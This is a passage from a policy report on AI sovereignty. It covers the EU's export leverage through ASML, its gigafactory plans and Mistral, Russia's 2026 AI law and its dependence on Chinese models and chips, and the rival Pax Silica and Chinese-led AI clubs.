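So the office can learn a lot about how a Chinese open-weight model behaves, but it can't easily find out how the developer trained or tested it. A European company that substantially retrains the model can become responsible for the new version. The office can then question that company, though the company may know little about the original training.

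### What ASML's machines do

Chipmakers print circuits onto silicon with light, and light of a shorter wavelength prints finer detail. Older advanced machines use deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, while ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. To produce this light, a laser hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second and turns them into a glowing plasma. Air and glass absorb the light, so it travels through a vacuum and bounces off extremely smooth mirrors made by the German company Zeiss.

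A factory can print fairly advanced chips on the older machines by exposing the same layer several times. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, does this for Huawei. The extra steps take time and spoil more chips, which is one reason Huawei can make so few.

ASML needed about two decades to turn EUV from a research project into a machine that factories could rely on. Its Japanese competitors, Nikon and Canon, gave up along the way. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts, and a rival would have to copy many of the suppliers as well as ASML itself. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government hoped for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Even then, China would have to build such machines in quantity and keep them running.

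### Who controls the machines and why a threat is hard to carry out

ASML needs a licence from the Dutch government to export its EUV machines. In 2019, after American pressure, the government let a licence for a sale to China lapse, and ASML has never delivered an EUV machine there. The government extended the controls to some older machines in 2023 and to more in 2024. China still provided over a third of ASML's sales in 2024, so the Netherlands has given up valuable sales to align with American policy.

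The United States also has direct power over ASML, which makes EUV light sources in San Diego and is subject to American rules on foreign chip-making equipment. If the Dutch stopped exports to pressure Washington, the Americans could block the parts ASML needs to build its machines.

The Commission can't withhold the machines by itself, because member states issue export licences. A 2023 law, the Anti-Coercion Instrument, allows the EU to restrict exports in response to economic pressure from another country. But a qualified majority of governments must first agree that coercion has taken place, and the Netherlands would have the most to lose.

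*Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) describes Europe's chipmaking machines as a possible "weapon" that could deny any country advanced AI chips. Against the United States, this weapon would work slowly, whereas Washington can have a model switched off in an afternoon. It would also harm others first, because the main buyers are chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea. Their existing machines would keep printing chips, so a halt in deliveries would mainly delay new factories. Refusing spare parts and repairs would do damage sooner, but to the same companies.

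A threat would also give customers a reason to pay for alternatives. Liu recalls that Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea in 2019, and the Koreans responded by developing their own supply. An EUV machine is much harder to replace than a chemical, so ASML could probably withstand such a dispute for some years, but its position would be weaker by the end.

Brookings advises Europe, Japan and South Korea not to use their chip equipment to apply pressure, and to rely on mutual dependence to restrain everyone. A more practical approach is to use ASML to bargain with Washington. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, no export control system for frontier AI will be credible without the countries that hold key parts of the supply chain. When Washington wants new controls on China, the Dutch can therefore reasonably ask for guaranteed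 access to American models in return. Safety evidence is harder to get this way, because ASML sells to chipmakers and has no dealings with most of the laboratories that would have to provide it.

### AI factories and gigafactories

The EU's existing public compute is in its "AI factories", supercomputers with support staff for start-ups and researchers. The EU had selected 19 by October 2025. One is built around Europe's most powerful supercomputer, JUPITER in Germany, which has about 24,000 Nvidia chips roughly comparable to the H100. JUPITER has about 2% of the computing power of Colossus 2, and it also has to serve climate scientists and physicists.

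The planned gigafactories are meant for training large models. The Commission announced them in February 2025 and opened the call for bids on 30 July 2026. It wants up to seven sites, with as much as €10 billion from public budgets and at least €20 billion from private investors. Stan (2026) notes in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* that the EU has committed only about €1 billion so far and that the chips will still be American.

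According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), each AI gigafactory will cost at least €4–5 billion, which private companies must raise in advance. The EU promises to buy computing time once a site is running, worth up to 17% of the cost of the site's computing equipment, and the participating countries must at least match this. A further €4 billion from the EU depends on its next long-term budget, which starts in 2028 and needs the consent of every member state.

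If the EU pays its full 17% share, €1 billion covers its part of equipment worth about €5.9 billion. That much equipment is enough for one or two complete sites or the first stage of several.

| | Cost | Computing power (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| One gigafactory | $4.7–5.8 billion | 140,000–180,000, if it gets as much computing per dollar as Colossus 2 |
| Huawei's Horinger site | $6.4 billion | 81,000 |
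| Colossus 2 | $35.8 billion | 1.1 million |
| All seven gigafactories | About $35 billion | About 1.1 million, on the same assumption |

The programme would thus buy about as much computing power as one American company already has at a single site, but spread it across seven sites. European buyers will probably get less for their money than the table assumes, since electricity is expensive in much of the EU, though chips will improve before the sites open.

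Finding customers may be as difficult as finding money. The tender lets the large American cloud companies act as anchor customers, and the services they sell from the site may fall outside its sovereignty conditions. Open Future points out that the companies most able to make a gigafactory profitable are the ones whose dominance it is meant to reduce. India has already had trouble finding enough users for its subsidised chips. The EU would at least not pay for half-built sites, because it buys computing time only after they open.

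### Mistral and the distance to the frontier

Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023, is the EU's leading developer of general-purpose models. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion. ASML supplied €1.3 billion of this and became Mistral's largest shareholder, financially linking Europe's two best-known AI companies. The round was a record for European AI but equaled less than 1% of US private AI investment that year.

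Mistral Large 3, an open-weight model released in December 2025, has 675 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are used for each token. Mistral trained it on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. Sarvam had more chips, each with about the same computing power, and Colossus 2 has roughly 370 times the computing power of Mistral's 3,000 chips. Mistral Large 3 was competitive with good open-weight models of the time, most of them Chinese, but well behind the best American models.

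Mistral has since moved further into infrastructure. In March 2026 it borrowed $830 million for a data centre south of Paris with 13,800 newer Nvidia chips, or about 3% of Colossus 2's computing power. It also hosts models from other developers, as Sarvam does. Brookings finds that Mistral increasingly depends on Nvidia's hardware, on Microsoft's financing and customers, and on selling regional computing capacity. Hosting may be good business, since European companies will pay to keep their data in Europe. But a company that makes its money by hosting other developers' models has less reason to spend billions on building its own.

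Public projects are smaller still. OpenEuroLLM, a group of about 20 European universities, companies and computing centres, has a budget of €37.4 million to build open models for European languages. In October 2025 the Commission announced a Frontier AI Initiative to bring European developers together. Neither provides nearly enough money for a model that could compete with the leading ones. To fund one, the EU would need money from other countries or a far larger budget of its own.

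### Renting compute from the Gulf

Jesse Marks proposes another source of capacity in *A Gulf-European Pathway to Middle Power AI*, published by the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington. European AI companies would rent chips in Saudi Arabia and the Emirates. Gulf data centres need customers, but American restrictions limit whom they can serve. Washington finds European companies acceptable, unlike Chinese ones. The European companies would get computing power without waiting for gigafactories and would depend less on American cloud companies.

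Gulf investors are already funding data centres in Europe. In June 2026, the Emirati investor MGX, Mistral and the French public bank Bpifrance agreed to expand their planned campus near Paris into a network of up to 3 gigawatts across France. Mistral will have priority access to the computing power. In September, the Emirates announced a €40 billion investment package for Germany that includes about 1 gigawatt of new data centres.

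The investments in Europe are the better part of the deal for Europeans. France protects the chips on its territory, and they would stay there if its relations with Abu Dhabi broke down. Chips in the Gulf are within range of Iranian missiles, and G42 can buy more without a licence only until April 2027. Nvidia supplies the chips in both places, so Europeans would rent computing power from a new owner while the US government kept control of the chip supply.

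A developer that rented computing power abroad would still have to comply with the AI Act, which applies to any model offered in the EU, wherever it was trained. Compliance would be harder to check, though, because French or German authorities can inspect a data centre on their own territory but would need the Emirates' permission to inspect one in Abu Dhabi.

### After the June order

The order came days after the EU had agreed with Anthropic on access to Mythos 5 for ENISA. The EU made many decisions on AI in the following months, but few were responses to the order. The enforcement date of 2 August had been in the AI Act for two years, and the EU had adopted the legal framework for gigafactories in early 2026.

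The Commission's July action plan on cybersecurity and AI addresses the problem more directly. According to the German Marshall Fund, it is supposed to strengthen European testing and create regular channels for secure access to advanced models. France's domestic intelligence agency decided in June to replace the American data company Palantir with a French supplier, and its German counterpart has also chosen a European alternative. The Fund expects this pattern to spread, with European systems used for national security data and American ones for ordinary business.

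The largest change came in Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's *State of the Union 2026 Address*. In September 2025, she had called a European AI "essential for our future independence". A year later, she argued that Europe need not develop frontier technology to get the most value from it (quoted in Soares and Jahangir, 2026, *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means*). She also said in the 2026 address that "only Europe can provide true sovereignty to Europeans".

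The programme that went with the speech focuses on using AI in fields where Europe has good data, such as health, transport and manufacturing. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) also promises to bring the main frontier laboratories together to discuss how Europe can help "pace the frontier", and to work with partners on testing and verification. The Commission seems to have concluded that influencing American laboratories is easier than replacing them.

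### France and the states closer to Washington

France is the strongest advocate of European technology. French leaders responded to the June order by calling for faster support for Mistral, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). France also opposed EU membership of the American-led Pax Silica group before the EU joined in late June, weeks after the order. It has a leading AI company, plenty of nuclear power for data centres and a long tradition of military independence, so it would gain more than most from a policy of buying European.

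Other member states have different interests. The Netherlands needs American cooperation to keep ASML operating. Ireland hosts the European headquarters of several American technology companies. Poland and the Baltic states rely on American forces to deter Russia, so they have good reason to avoid a dispute over software.

The same division appeared in an earlier dispute about cloud services. France wanted the EU's highest security certificate to go only to providers not subject to foreign law, which would have excluded the American companies. The Netherlands, Ireland, Sweden and others objected that this was protectionism and would leave them with worse services. The 2024 draft dropped the requirement.

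Member states that support sovereignty also argue over who will host the computing power, whose company will lead and who will pay. Brookings regards this fragmentation as Europe's deeper problem. The plan for up to seven gigafactories would let more governments host one, but a single large site would be more useful to a frontier developer.

### Sovereignty, adoption and safety evidence

The main argument for technological sovereignty is that Europe's hospitals, power companies and armed forces will rely on AI, which a foreign government could interrupt in a crisis. Brookings adds that regulation without independent capability is only "dependence management". A European AI industry would also keep skilled people in Europe, including some who could test foreign models for the AI Office.

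Those who would buy access and concentrate on adoption argue that Europe would have to spend tens of billions of euros a year to approach the frontier, and might still end up with models that its own companies did not want. Chinese open-weight models already provide a cheap fallback for ordinary work. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* also disputes that the June order was a weapon against Europe. It argues that the government wanted to address a safety problem and that export control was probably the only legal tool available.

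I think the choice looks different if the aim is to get safety evidence from foreign developers.

A developer will hand over evidence if losing European customers would cost it more than complying. But the EU can credibly threaten to remove a model from its market only if Europeans can manage without it.

Wider adoption has opposite effects on these two conditions. It makes the European market more valuable to OpenAI or Anthropic, so they have more to lose. But it also makes a ban more painful for Europeans, and the AI Office is unlikely to order one that would disconnect half the continent's hospitals. A fallback would make a ban less painful without reducing what the companies have to lose, provided that Europeans keep buying the American models in normal times. Open-weight models on European computers would usually be a good enough fallback, except in cyber defence.

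A strong European developer might oppose strict rules. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding obligations for general-purpose models, partly to protect Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha. In July 2025, the chief executives of Mistral and ASML were among the business leaders who asked the Commission to pause the AI Act for two years. As Europe invests more in its own models, its governments will hear more often that safety rules hurt European companies first.

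Public compute could help the AI Office if governments used some of the time they buy in gigafactories to test models. Testing a model takes far less computing power than training one, so a single site would provide more than enough. The office is shorter of people who know how to run the tests than of computing power, and hiring another hundred would cost very little compared with a €4 billion data centre.

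## How Russia builds sovereign AI on Chinese technology

Russia has nothing like ASML or the EU's large market to bargain with. Sanctions bar it from buying advanced chips openly, and the leading American laboratories don't offer their models there. The Russian government has made independence in AI a legal goal, but Russian developers and companies increasingly rely on models that Chinese laboratories release for free. A July 2026 law allows for this by offering official status to Russian models with foreign components.

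### The law of 26 July 2026

President Vladimir Putin signed Russia's first AI law, Federal Law No. 243-FZ, on 26 July. It has only 13 articles and leaves most details to later regulations. It applies to large general-purpose models, which it defines as having at least a billion parameters.

The threshold of a billion parameters is very low. A model that size can run on a phone, and even the smaller of Sarvam's two Indian models has 30 times as many parameters. The Russian law therefore covers nearly every language model that a company might build a product on. Unlike exceeding the EU's threshold of 10^25 training operations, exceeding Russia's is hardly a sign that a model is dangerous. *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026), a summary by the law firm sl.legal, lists safety among the law's aims, but the checks it describes concern who made a model, where it runs and whether its answers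 are acceptable.

The law creates two categories of approved model, "sovereign" and "national". The table draws on *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026) and the Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling*.

| | Sovereign model | National model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | A company at least half in Russian ownership | The same |
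| Components | All from the Russian developer | May include foreign components under an open licence |
| Control | The developer controls the model throughout its life and can reproduce it in full | The developer must keep control of the foreign components |
| Data centres | In Russia and owned by Russian companies | The same |
| Content | Must comply with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values" | The same |

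Developers in both categories can apply for state support. They may also train on openly available copyrighted works without asking the owners. The government can restrict certain uses to sovereign or national models, probably starting with the state's own information systems. Other models, including foreign ones, remain legal.

The general provisions took effect on 1 September 2026, but the stricter criteria for the two categories apply only from 1 March 2027. The government still has to decide how to grant each status, how to check the models and which sectors must use them. It has not yet set penalties.

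An organisation already using another model on 1 March 2027 does not have to switch before September 2032, provided it keeps its data in Russia. A ministry that installs a Chinese model on a Russian server this winter could therefore keep it for five and a half years, which gives officials a reason to install one soon.

### The test of values

The Kremlin has used the phrase "traditional values" for years to justify censorship and to describe its conflict with the West. A 2022 presidential decree listed the United States among the threats to these values.

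The law requires developers to satisfy the state that their models follow existing limits on speech, including speech about the war in Ukraine, but it doesn't list forbidden questions. The Atlantic Council expects developers to refuse more requests than the rules require, as a precaution. Alexander Shoitov, a deputy minister at the digital development ministry, which drafted the law, said in April that AI should have censorship at both the input and the output. A 2025 study had already found that GigaChat and YandexGPT, the best-known Russian models, often refused to answer sensitive questions.

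Russian developers will gain practice with the kind of filter that American laboratories use to block dangerous requests, but the law gives them more reason to use it on political questions.

Putin warned in November that a model trained on foreign values "imperceptibly" passes them on to millions of users. This is awkward for Russian developers who build on Chinese models, because the warning applies to those as much as to American ones. A developer can retrain a Chinese model to give approved answers about Ukraine, but can't easily find every tendency left over from its original training.

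### Why the law has a second category

At a Kremlin meeting in April 2026, Putin asked for Russian developers to carry out every stage of building and training large models without foreign algorithm libraries, according to www1.ru's *The Kremlin Discusses a Complete Transition to Sovereign AI* (2026). Three months later he signed a much looser law that lets national models use foreign components.

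The concession reflects Russian companies' practice of building on Chinese models. Yandex, the country's largest internet company, disclosed in 2025 that it had trained YandexGPT 5 Pro starting from the parameters of Qwen 2.5, the Alibaba model behind the first K2 Think. T-Bank, a large private bank, also built its T-Pro models on Qwen. A law that recognised only sovereign models would have excluded models like these from state support and reserved uses, leaving Sberbank, the state-controlled bank that develops GigaChat, with few domestic competitors.

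Sberbank says it trained GigaChat 3 Ultra, an open-weight model released in November 2025, from scratch, but the model follows a design that DeepSeek published. Copying a published design creates no lasting dependence, but it shows how hard it would be to remove all foreign influence. Most AI developers use PyTorch, a free programming library that began at Meta. The government's definition of a component will determine whether a sovereign model may use it.

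### How far behind GigaChat and YandexGPT are

The current Russian models include GigaChat 3.5 Ultra and YandexGPT Pro 5.1, according to 凤凰网's *消失的大国* (2026), a Chinese commentary. In Yandex's internal tests, its model matched high-end commercial models on more than 60% of a set of tasks specific to Russian. The comparison is narrow, but most of Yandex's customers need a model that works in Russian. Yandex's browser, which includes an AI assistant, has 71 million monthly users. Sanctions helped Yandex by pushing Western products out of the market.

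The heads of Sberbank and of AI development at Yandex both admitted at a cybersecurity conference in September that Russia's AI industry is behind those of China and the US (BFM.ru, 2026, *«Сбер» и «Яндекс» признали отставание российской ИИ-отрасли от Китая и США*). Anton Frolov, who runs Sberbank's work on generative AI, estimated the lag at about six months for Chinese models and perhaps 12 for the best American ones. He told the state broadcaster that this was not fatal, and that following others lets Russian developers spend far less (Фещук, 2026, *В Сбербанке сообщили о темпах и основных векторах развития ИИ-моделей в России*).

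Frolov has an interest in making the gap look small, but even his estimate implies a serious disadvantage in cyber defence. With a year's lag, Russia would get its own equivalent of Claude Mythos Preview around April 2027. By then, its opponents would have had a year to use the original and its successors to search Russian software for vulnerabilities. If Frolov is right, Russia would also soon have a model with abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release.

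### Chips and computing power

Russia's imports of graphics processors and other AI chips were 84% lower in 2024 than before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by the Atlantic Council. The figure leaves out some shipments that reach Russia through third countries, so the real fall was probably smaller. But computing power elsewhere has grown so fast that Russia would have fallen behind even if its imports had stayed level.

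Chips bought through intermediaries are also less useful for training large models. Training requires a cluster of thousands of matching chips that work together for weeks, preferably with the manufacturer's support, and this is hard to assemble from indirect purchases. A drone needs only a few small chips, so indirect imports help the army more than Sberbank.

Yandex and Sberbank built five of Russia's best-known AI supercomputers before the toughest sanctions, using Nvidia's A100 and V100 chips, the two generations before the H100. By their published specifications, the five together have about as much computing power as 1,600 H100s. That is less than half of what the Indian government's programme gave Sarvam for six months. If engineers could link the five machines and run them at 30% of peak speed, reaching 10^25 operations would take about eight months. Matching the estimated training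 computation of GPT-4, a model from 2023, would take 16 months. Both companies have presumably bought more chips since.

Russia's official target is also modest. It plans to expand its computing capacity from 0.073 exaflops to 1 exaflop by 2030, according to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. (One exaflop is a billion billion operations a second.) The starting figure matches the combined scores of Russia's machines in the TOP500, the standard ranking of supercomputers. If the target uses the same measure, Russia's goal for the whole country is about what one German supercomputer, JUPITER, already scores in that ranking.

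Sberbank said in May 2026 that it was looking for Chinese chips to power GigaChat. It will have to compete for them with China's own laboratories, which can't get enough, and it would also have to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips. China can therefore supply Russia with good models far more easily than with the hardware to train new ones.

### Emigration, war spending and drone strikes

Russia's traditional strength in mathematics hasn't made up for its lack of chips, partly because many of the people it trains leave. The digital minister said in December 2022 that about 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of the total, had gone abroad that year. Some left because of the war or the draft, but pay is also a factor. According to 凤凰网, a top algorithm specialist in Moscow may earn a few hundred thousand dollars a year, while Silicon Valley pays several times as much, plus shares.

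The government hopes to replace them. It wants universities to produce 15,500 AI specialists a year by 2030, up from 3,048 in 2022, CSIS reports. But new graduates can't immediately do the work of experienced researchers, and the best will have the same reasons to leave.

The war also takes money that might have gone to research. *Η Ρωσία ονειρεύεται την AI του μέλλοντος* (Νιάκα, 2026) lists high military spending among the main obstacles to Russian AI, along with emigration and the shortage of chips. Russia spent about 0.94% of its GDP on research and development in 2023, compared with 2.6% in China. Russia's 2025 budget set aside about 6.3% of GDP for defence. Some of that pays for military AI, but little of it is likely to help build a general-purpose model.

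Since October 2026, Ukrainian drones have struck data centres run by Sberbank and Yandex, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026), which adds that the industry was already short of chips and electricity. A Russian company that loses processors may wait a long time for new ones, whereas Amazon, which lost equipment to Iranian attacks in the Gulf, can order more from Nvidia.

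### What Russian companies and the armed forces use

Many Russian businesses have begun to use Chinese models because the models are cheap and can run inside the country. Customers of the cloud provider MTS Web Services used 400 billion tokens from Chinese models in the first half of 2026, 11 times as many as in all of 2025, according to data given to the newspaper Kommersant and reported in The Moscow Times' *Russian Businesses Turn to Chinese AI Models as Demand Surges* (2026). The numbers are approximate, since those for Qwen and two other models add up to more than 400 billion.

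The growth started from almost nothing. At Sarvam's price of about $0.26 per million tokens, 400 billion tokens would cost only about $104,000. These figures exclude companies that run downloaded models on their own computers, which may account for much more use.

Customers' choices are clearer on Yandex's platform, where Qwen accounts for 21.2% of the tokens they use and DeepSeek for 13.5%. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models, which anyone can download despite the sanctions, account for 7.5%. Chinese models are thus the most used foreign models on the platform, where Yandex also sells a competing model of its own.

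The state and the armed forces are just as willing to mix suppliers. CSIS finds that Russia is not competing at the frontier and mostly builds applications on foreign open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama, Mistral's models, Qwen and DeepSeek. Russian developers adapt these models for government and military use.

Language models are only part of Russia's military AI. A drone's onboard software does narrower tasks, such as navigating without a satellite signal or recognising a target, and must run on a small, cheap computer. CSIS concludes that Russia has probably already used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. Ukrainian specialists who examined intercepted V2Us found none of the communication parts an operator would need to control them.

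CSIS also examined 705 AI-related components from Russian drones. American companies made more than half of them, including 57% of the processors, while Chinese companies made less than 9%. Most were ordinary commercial electronics, which pass through so many intermediaries that exporters can't easily control where they end up. Export controls have therefore hindered Russia's training of large models far more than its use of AI in weapons.

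### What a buyer of Russian AI would control

The July law makes promoting Russian AI abroad a national aim. Sberbank had started earlier. According to the Atlantic Council, its first deputy chief executive, Alexander Vedyakhin, told Reuters in June that the bank was looking to countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania that want their own AI but can't afford to build it. He acknowledged that the first systems might be slower and less advanced than the best foreign ones, but said they would be cheaper and easier to adapt to local needs.

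The Atlantic Council points out that the law doesn't specify what such a customer would own. A government might receive a copy of the model that it can run and alter as it likes, or only a connection to a service in Russia.

| | Service hosted in Russia | Russian model on the buyer's computers, with Russian maintenance | Open-weight model that the buyer runs alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can Moscow cut it off? | Yes, within hours | It can withhold updates and support | No |
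| Who can see users' questions? | The provider, and the Russian state through its legal powers | The buyer, and the provider if maintenance gives it access | The buyer |
| Who decides what the model refuses to answer? | The provider | The provider, unless the contract lets the buyer retrain the model | The buyer, if it has staff who can retrain the model |
| Whose chips does it need? | Russia's | The buyer's | The buyer's |

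A hosted service would leave the buyer as dependent on Moscow as Anthropic's foreign customers were on Washington in June. It would also use chips that Russia can hardly spare. A copy of the model on local computers would be much closer to what most governments mean by sovereign AI, but many countries on Sberbank's list have few suitable chips or engineers.

Under the law, a model must process users' questions in data centres in Russia to count as sovereign or national. If the regulations apply this rule to foreign customers too, their questions would also be processed in Russia, so the model would not be sovereign for them. If the regulations exempt foreign customers, Sberbank could install copies abroad, but buyers would still need to know who controls the updates and filters.

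Russia's nuclear exports are a successful precedent for selling AI abroad. The state company Rosatom builds reactors in other countries, often with Russian loans, and then supplies fuel and maintenance for decades. In 2017 Putin promised that if Russia became a leader in AI, it would share its knowledge as it shares nuclear technology. But few other companies can fuel or repair a Russian reactor, whereas a government can replace GigaChat by downloading Qwen for free. A national model bought from Russia may itself be an altered version of Qwen.

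Sberbank can still offer things that a free download lacks, such as installation, training for officials, a local-language version and technical support. Some buyers may also like the censorship. The Atlantic Council warns that an authoritarian government could have the system suppress opposition material or flag people who ask sensitive questions. The government could order the same changes to an open-weight model, but Russian companies have experience building such filters and no obvious reason to refuse.

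### Russian electricity for both rivals

Kirill Dmitriev, who heads Russia's sovereign wealth fund and represents Putin in talks with Washington, has been trying to attract foreign data centres. In June 2026 he said Russia had the cheapest energy in the world and that this could interest every country except China (Вести.ru's *Дмитриев указал на стоимость энергии для дата-центров в России*). In October he spoke of active talks with the United States on energy and joint AI data centres (RT на русском's *Дмитриев* (2026)). By November he was offering Russian energy for data centres that would serve both the United States and China.

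According to Сидорова (2026), *Дешевое электричество, холод и мощности АЭС*, he added on 1 December that foreign companies were interested and that Russia's nuclear and hydroelectric plants had spare capacity. This seems to conflict with Russian AI companies' complaints of a power shortage. Both could be true if the spare power is far from the cities where those companies built their data centres, and Putin has called for better electricity grids.

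The offer is unlikely to lead to much construction while the war lasts. An American company would need Washington's permission to send advanced chips to Russia, as well as insurance against Ukrainian drone strikes. Chinese companies face less political risk, but they already have more electricity at home than their chips can use. Dmitriev loses nothing by making the offer, though, and the prospect of joint projects gives American businesses a reason to favour lifting sanctions.

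### Putin's speeches of 2017 and 2026

In September 2017 Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would "become the ruler of the world". He recalled the remark on 26 November 2026 at AI Journey, Sberbank's annual conference, but said that the situation had changed radically and that the most advanced AI no longer guaranteed technological superiority, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Putin, yabancı yapay zeka teknolojilerine bağımlılık konusunda uyardı*.

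РБК's *Путин пересмотрел свои слова о «властелине мира» в сфере ИИ* (2026) agrees with Anadolu that Putin revised his view that AI leaders would become masters of the world, and the passages in Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026) support this. Infox.ru's *Страна-лидер в ИИ станет властелином миро* (2026) reported almost the opposite, that he had repeated the warning, probably because it mistook his recollection of the earlier remark for his current position.

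Putin now puts more weight on using AI throughout the economy, partly to make up for a shortage of workers. At an event hosted by a bank that is also Russia's leading AI developer, he said that the most advanced models were getting more expensive, that their commercial success was not guaranteed, and that banks lending to such projects should consider the risk.

His view of dependence has hardened. He said Russia must not be in a position where someone "presses a button" and everything stops working. According to Anadolu, he added that this had happened to Russia before, presumably referring to the Western companies that withdrew their software and services after the invasion. He asked the government for further measures, including new laws, to speed up the use of Russian models. But he also argued against excessive bans, saying that blocking technologies doesn't work.

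Putin's speech resembles Ursula von der Leyen's change of position two months earlier. Leaders who can't reach the frontier have an obvious motive to say it matters less. They could also be right, at least for the factories and offices that both leaders want to modernise. But Putin hasn't given up on large Russian models. He said Russia must set its own requirements for their safety and behaviour, and he ordered the development of nuclear plants to power AI.

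### Client, pragmatist or hedger

China has supplied Russia with a great deal of AI technology but has so far gained little direct control over Russian AI. Russia increasingly uses Qwen and DeepSeek, is looking for Chinese chips and has signed the Shanghai agreement on China's new AI organisation. But Beijing can't withdraw open-weight models that Russians have already downloaded, and it could stop releasing new ones only by keeping them from everyone else too. Most of the AI components in Russia's drones are not Chinese, and Russia's supercomputers run on Nvidia chips. China would gain more control if Sberbank rebuilt its computing around Huawei's chips, because Sberbank would then need Huawei for every expansion and software update.

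CSIS more accurately describes Russia as currently applying AI built by others, above all in war. Russia's national AI strategy names the United States and China as the leaders and doesn't present Russia as their rival at the frontier. Russia's resistance to binding limits on autonomous weapons in UN talks also fits this description, since such weapons are where it gets the most from modest technology. The government accepts a secondary role because it lacks chips, money and people, but it isn't content with that role. It still supports GigaChat, which it would hardly need if Qwen were enough.

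Officials also want to hedge. Dmitriev courts American investors while Sberbank looks for Chinese chips, and the July law leaves foreign models legal. But hedging gives Russia little protection. India can play suppliers off against each other because both sides want its business. Russia has no American option for advanced chips unless Washington lifts its restrictions, and Huawei has few to sell even to friendly countries. Until one of those things changes, Russia can choose freely among other countries' published models but will struggle to train a competitive one of its own.

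## Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization as rival clubs

Russia has joined the Chinese-led World AI Cooperation Organization, while India, Qatar, the Emirates and the EU have signed Pax Silica, an American-led declaration. Beijing and Washington use these clubs to recruit other states. Both clubs have grown quickly, but neither has yet given its members a right to chips or models.

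### What Pax Silica's signatories promise

The US State Department launched Pax Silica on 12 December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF, lists seven countries that signed the declaration at the launch: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*, which reprints the declaration, also lists the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates, but they signed later.

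The Pax Silica declaration is short and vague. Most of its sentences begin with phrases like "we believe", "we encourage" or "we seek". Signatories say they want to depend less on unreliable suppliers, resist dumping, screen investments and protect sensitive technology. *Pax Silica*, an analysis from Spain's Elcano Royal Institute, calls the declaration a non-binding statement of intent that introduces no new semiconductor policies.

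In one sentence, the declaration comes close to promising access, saying that the signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. It doesn't define a trusted partner or mention quantities or dates. A government whose chip licence is delayed in Washington could quote the sentence to American officials but couldn't enforce it.

The text of the *Pax Silica Declaration* has also become milder. The table compares the original with the version put to Lithuania's government, whose foreign ministry proposed joining in August 2026, according to the Lithuanian Government Chancellery's *Pažyma dėl bendradarbiavimo su Jungtinėmis Amerikos Valstijomis* (2026).

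| Subject | December 2025 | Version put to Lithuania |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on suppliers | Reduce "coercive dependencies" | Reduce "excessive dependencies" |
| Unfair trade | "State-backed overcapacity" | "Overcapacity" |
| Threats to sensitive technology | "Countries or entities of concern" | Names no source of the threat |
| Telecoms and data centres | Build only trusted networks, free from control by countries of concern | Build trusted networks |
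| American leadership | Recalls President Trump's call for the United States to lead | Leaves this out |

The original wording on networks was plainly aimed at Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, while the later version does not rule out buying from them. The stricter original wording may have made little difference in practice. The United Arab Emirates joined within weeks of the launch, presumably on the original text, and its mobile networks still contain Huawei equipment.

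### The accessions and the two membership figures

Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed Pax Silica in January 2026, India in February and the Philippines in April. Indian newspapers presented it as a semiconductor club, although the State Department always described it as more about AI (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

The EU took longer, partly because France held up the Commission's mandate in March, according to Agence Europe's *Semiconductors*. Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission* describes the conditions that eventually satisfied member states. Joining would leave the EU free to make its own rules and would not affect its export controls or investment screening. The Commission apparently did not think Pax Silica itself guaranteed Europe's access to advanced chips. It said it was joining on the understanding that the EU–US Joint Statement of August 2025 did,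 and it planned to ask Washington to confirm this.

A European Commission spokesman said that an official had travelled to the United States to sign the Pax Silica declaration on Tuesday 23 June (Adnkronos' *EU, ‘Pax Silica signed, senior official at summit today’* (2026)). Many sources instead date the EU's accession to 25 June, when Pax Silica held its second summit and the Commission published *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

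Reports from the summit give Pax Silica either 24 or 35 members, depending on which document's signatories they count. The 24 had signed the declaration, and the 35 had signed a separate statement on AI opportunity. "Today, we're at 24 and 35 countries that have signed the joint statement," said Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who designed Pax Silica, in IANS's *AI security* (2026). Estonia, for example, signed only the statement and became an observer, according to the Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (2026).

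The accessions also add up to 24. Before the June summit, Pax Silica had 15 signatories: the original seven plus Qatar, the Emirates, India, the Philippines, Greece, Sweden, Finland and Norway. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reports that the State Department then announced nine more. They were the EU, the Netherlands, Germany, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan, Panama and Italy. Startmag's *All about Pax Silica, the American anti-China alliance for artificial intelligence* confirms Italy's membership. The total counts the EU as one signatory alongside several of its member states. By August ITIF counted 25.

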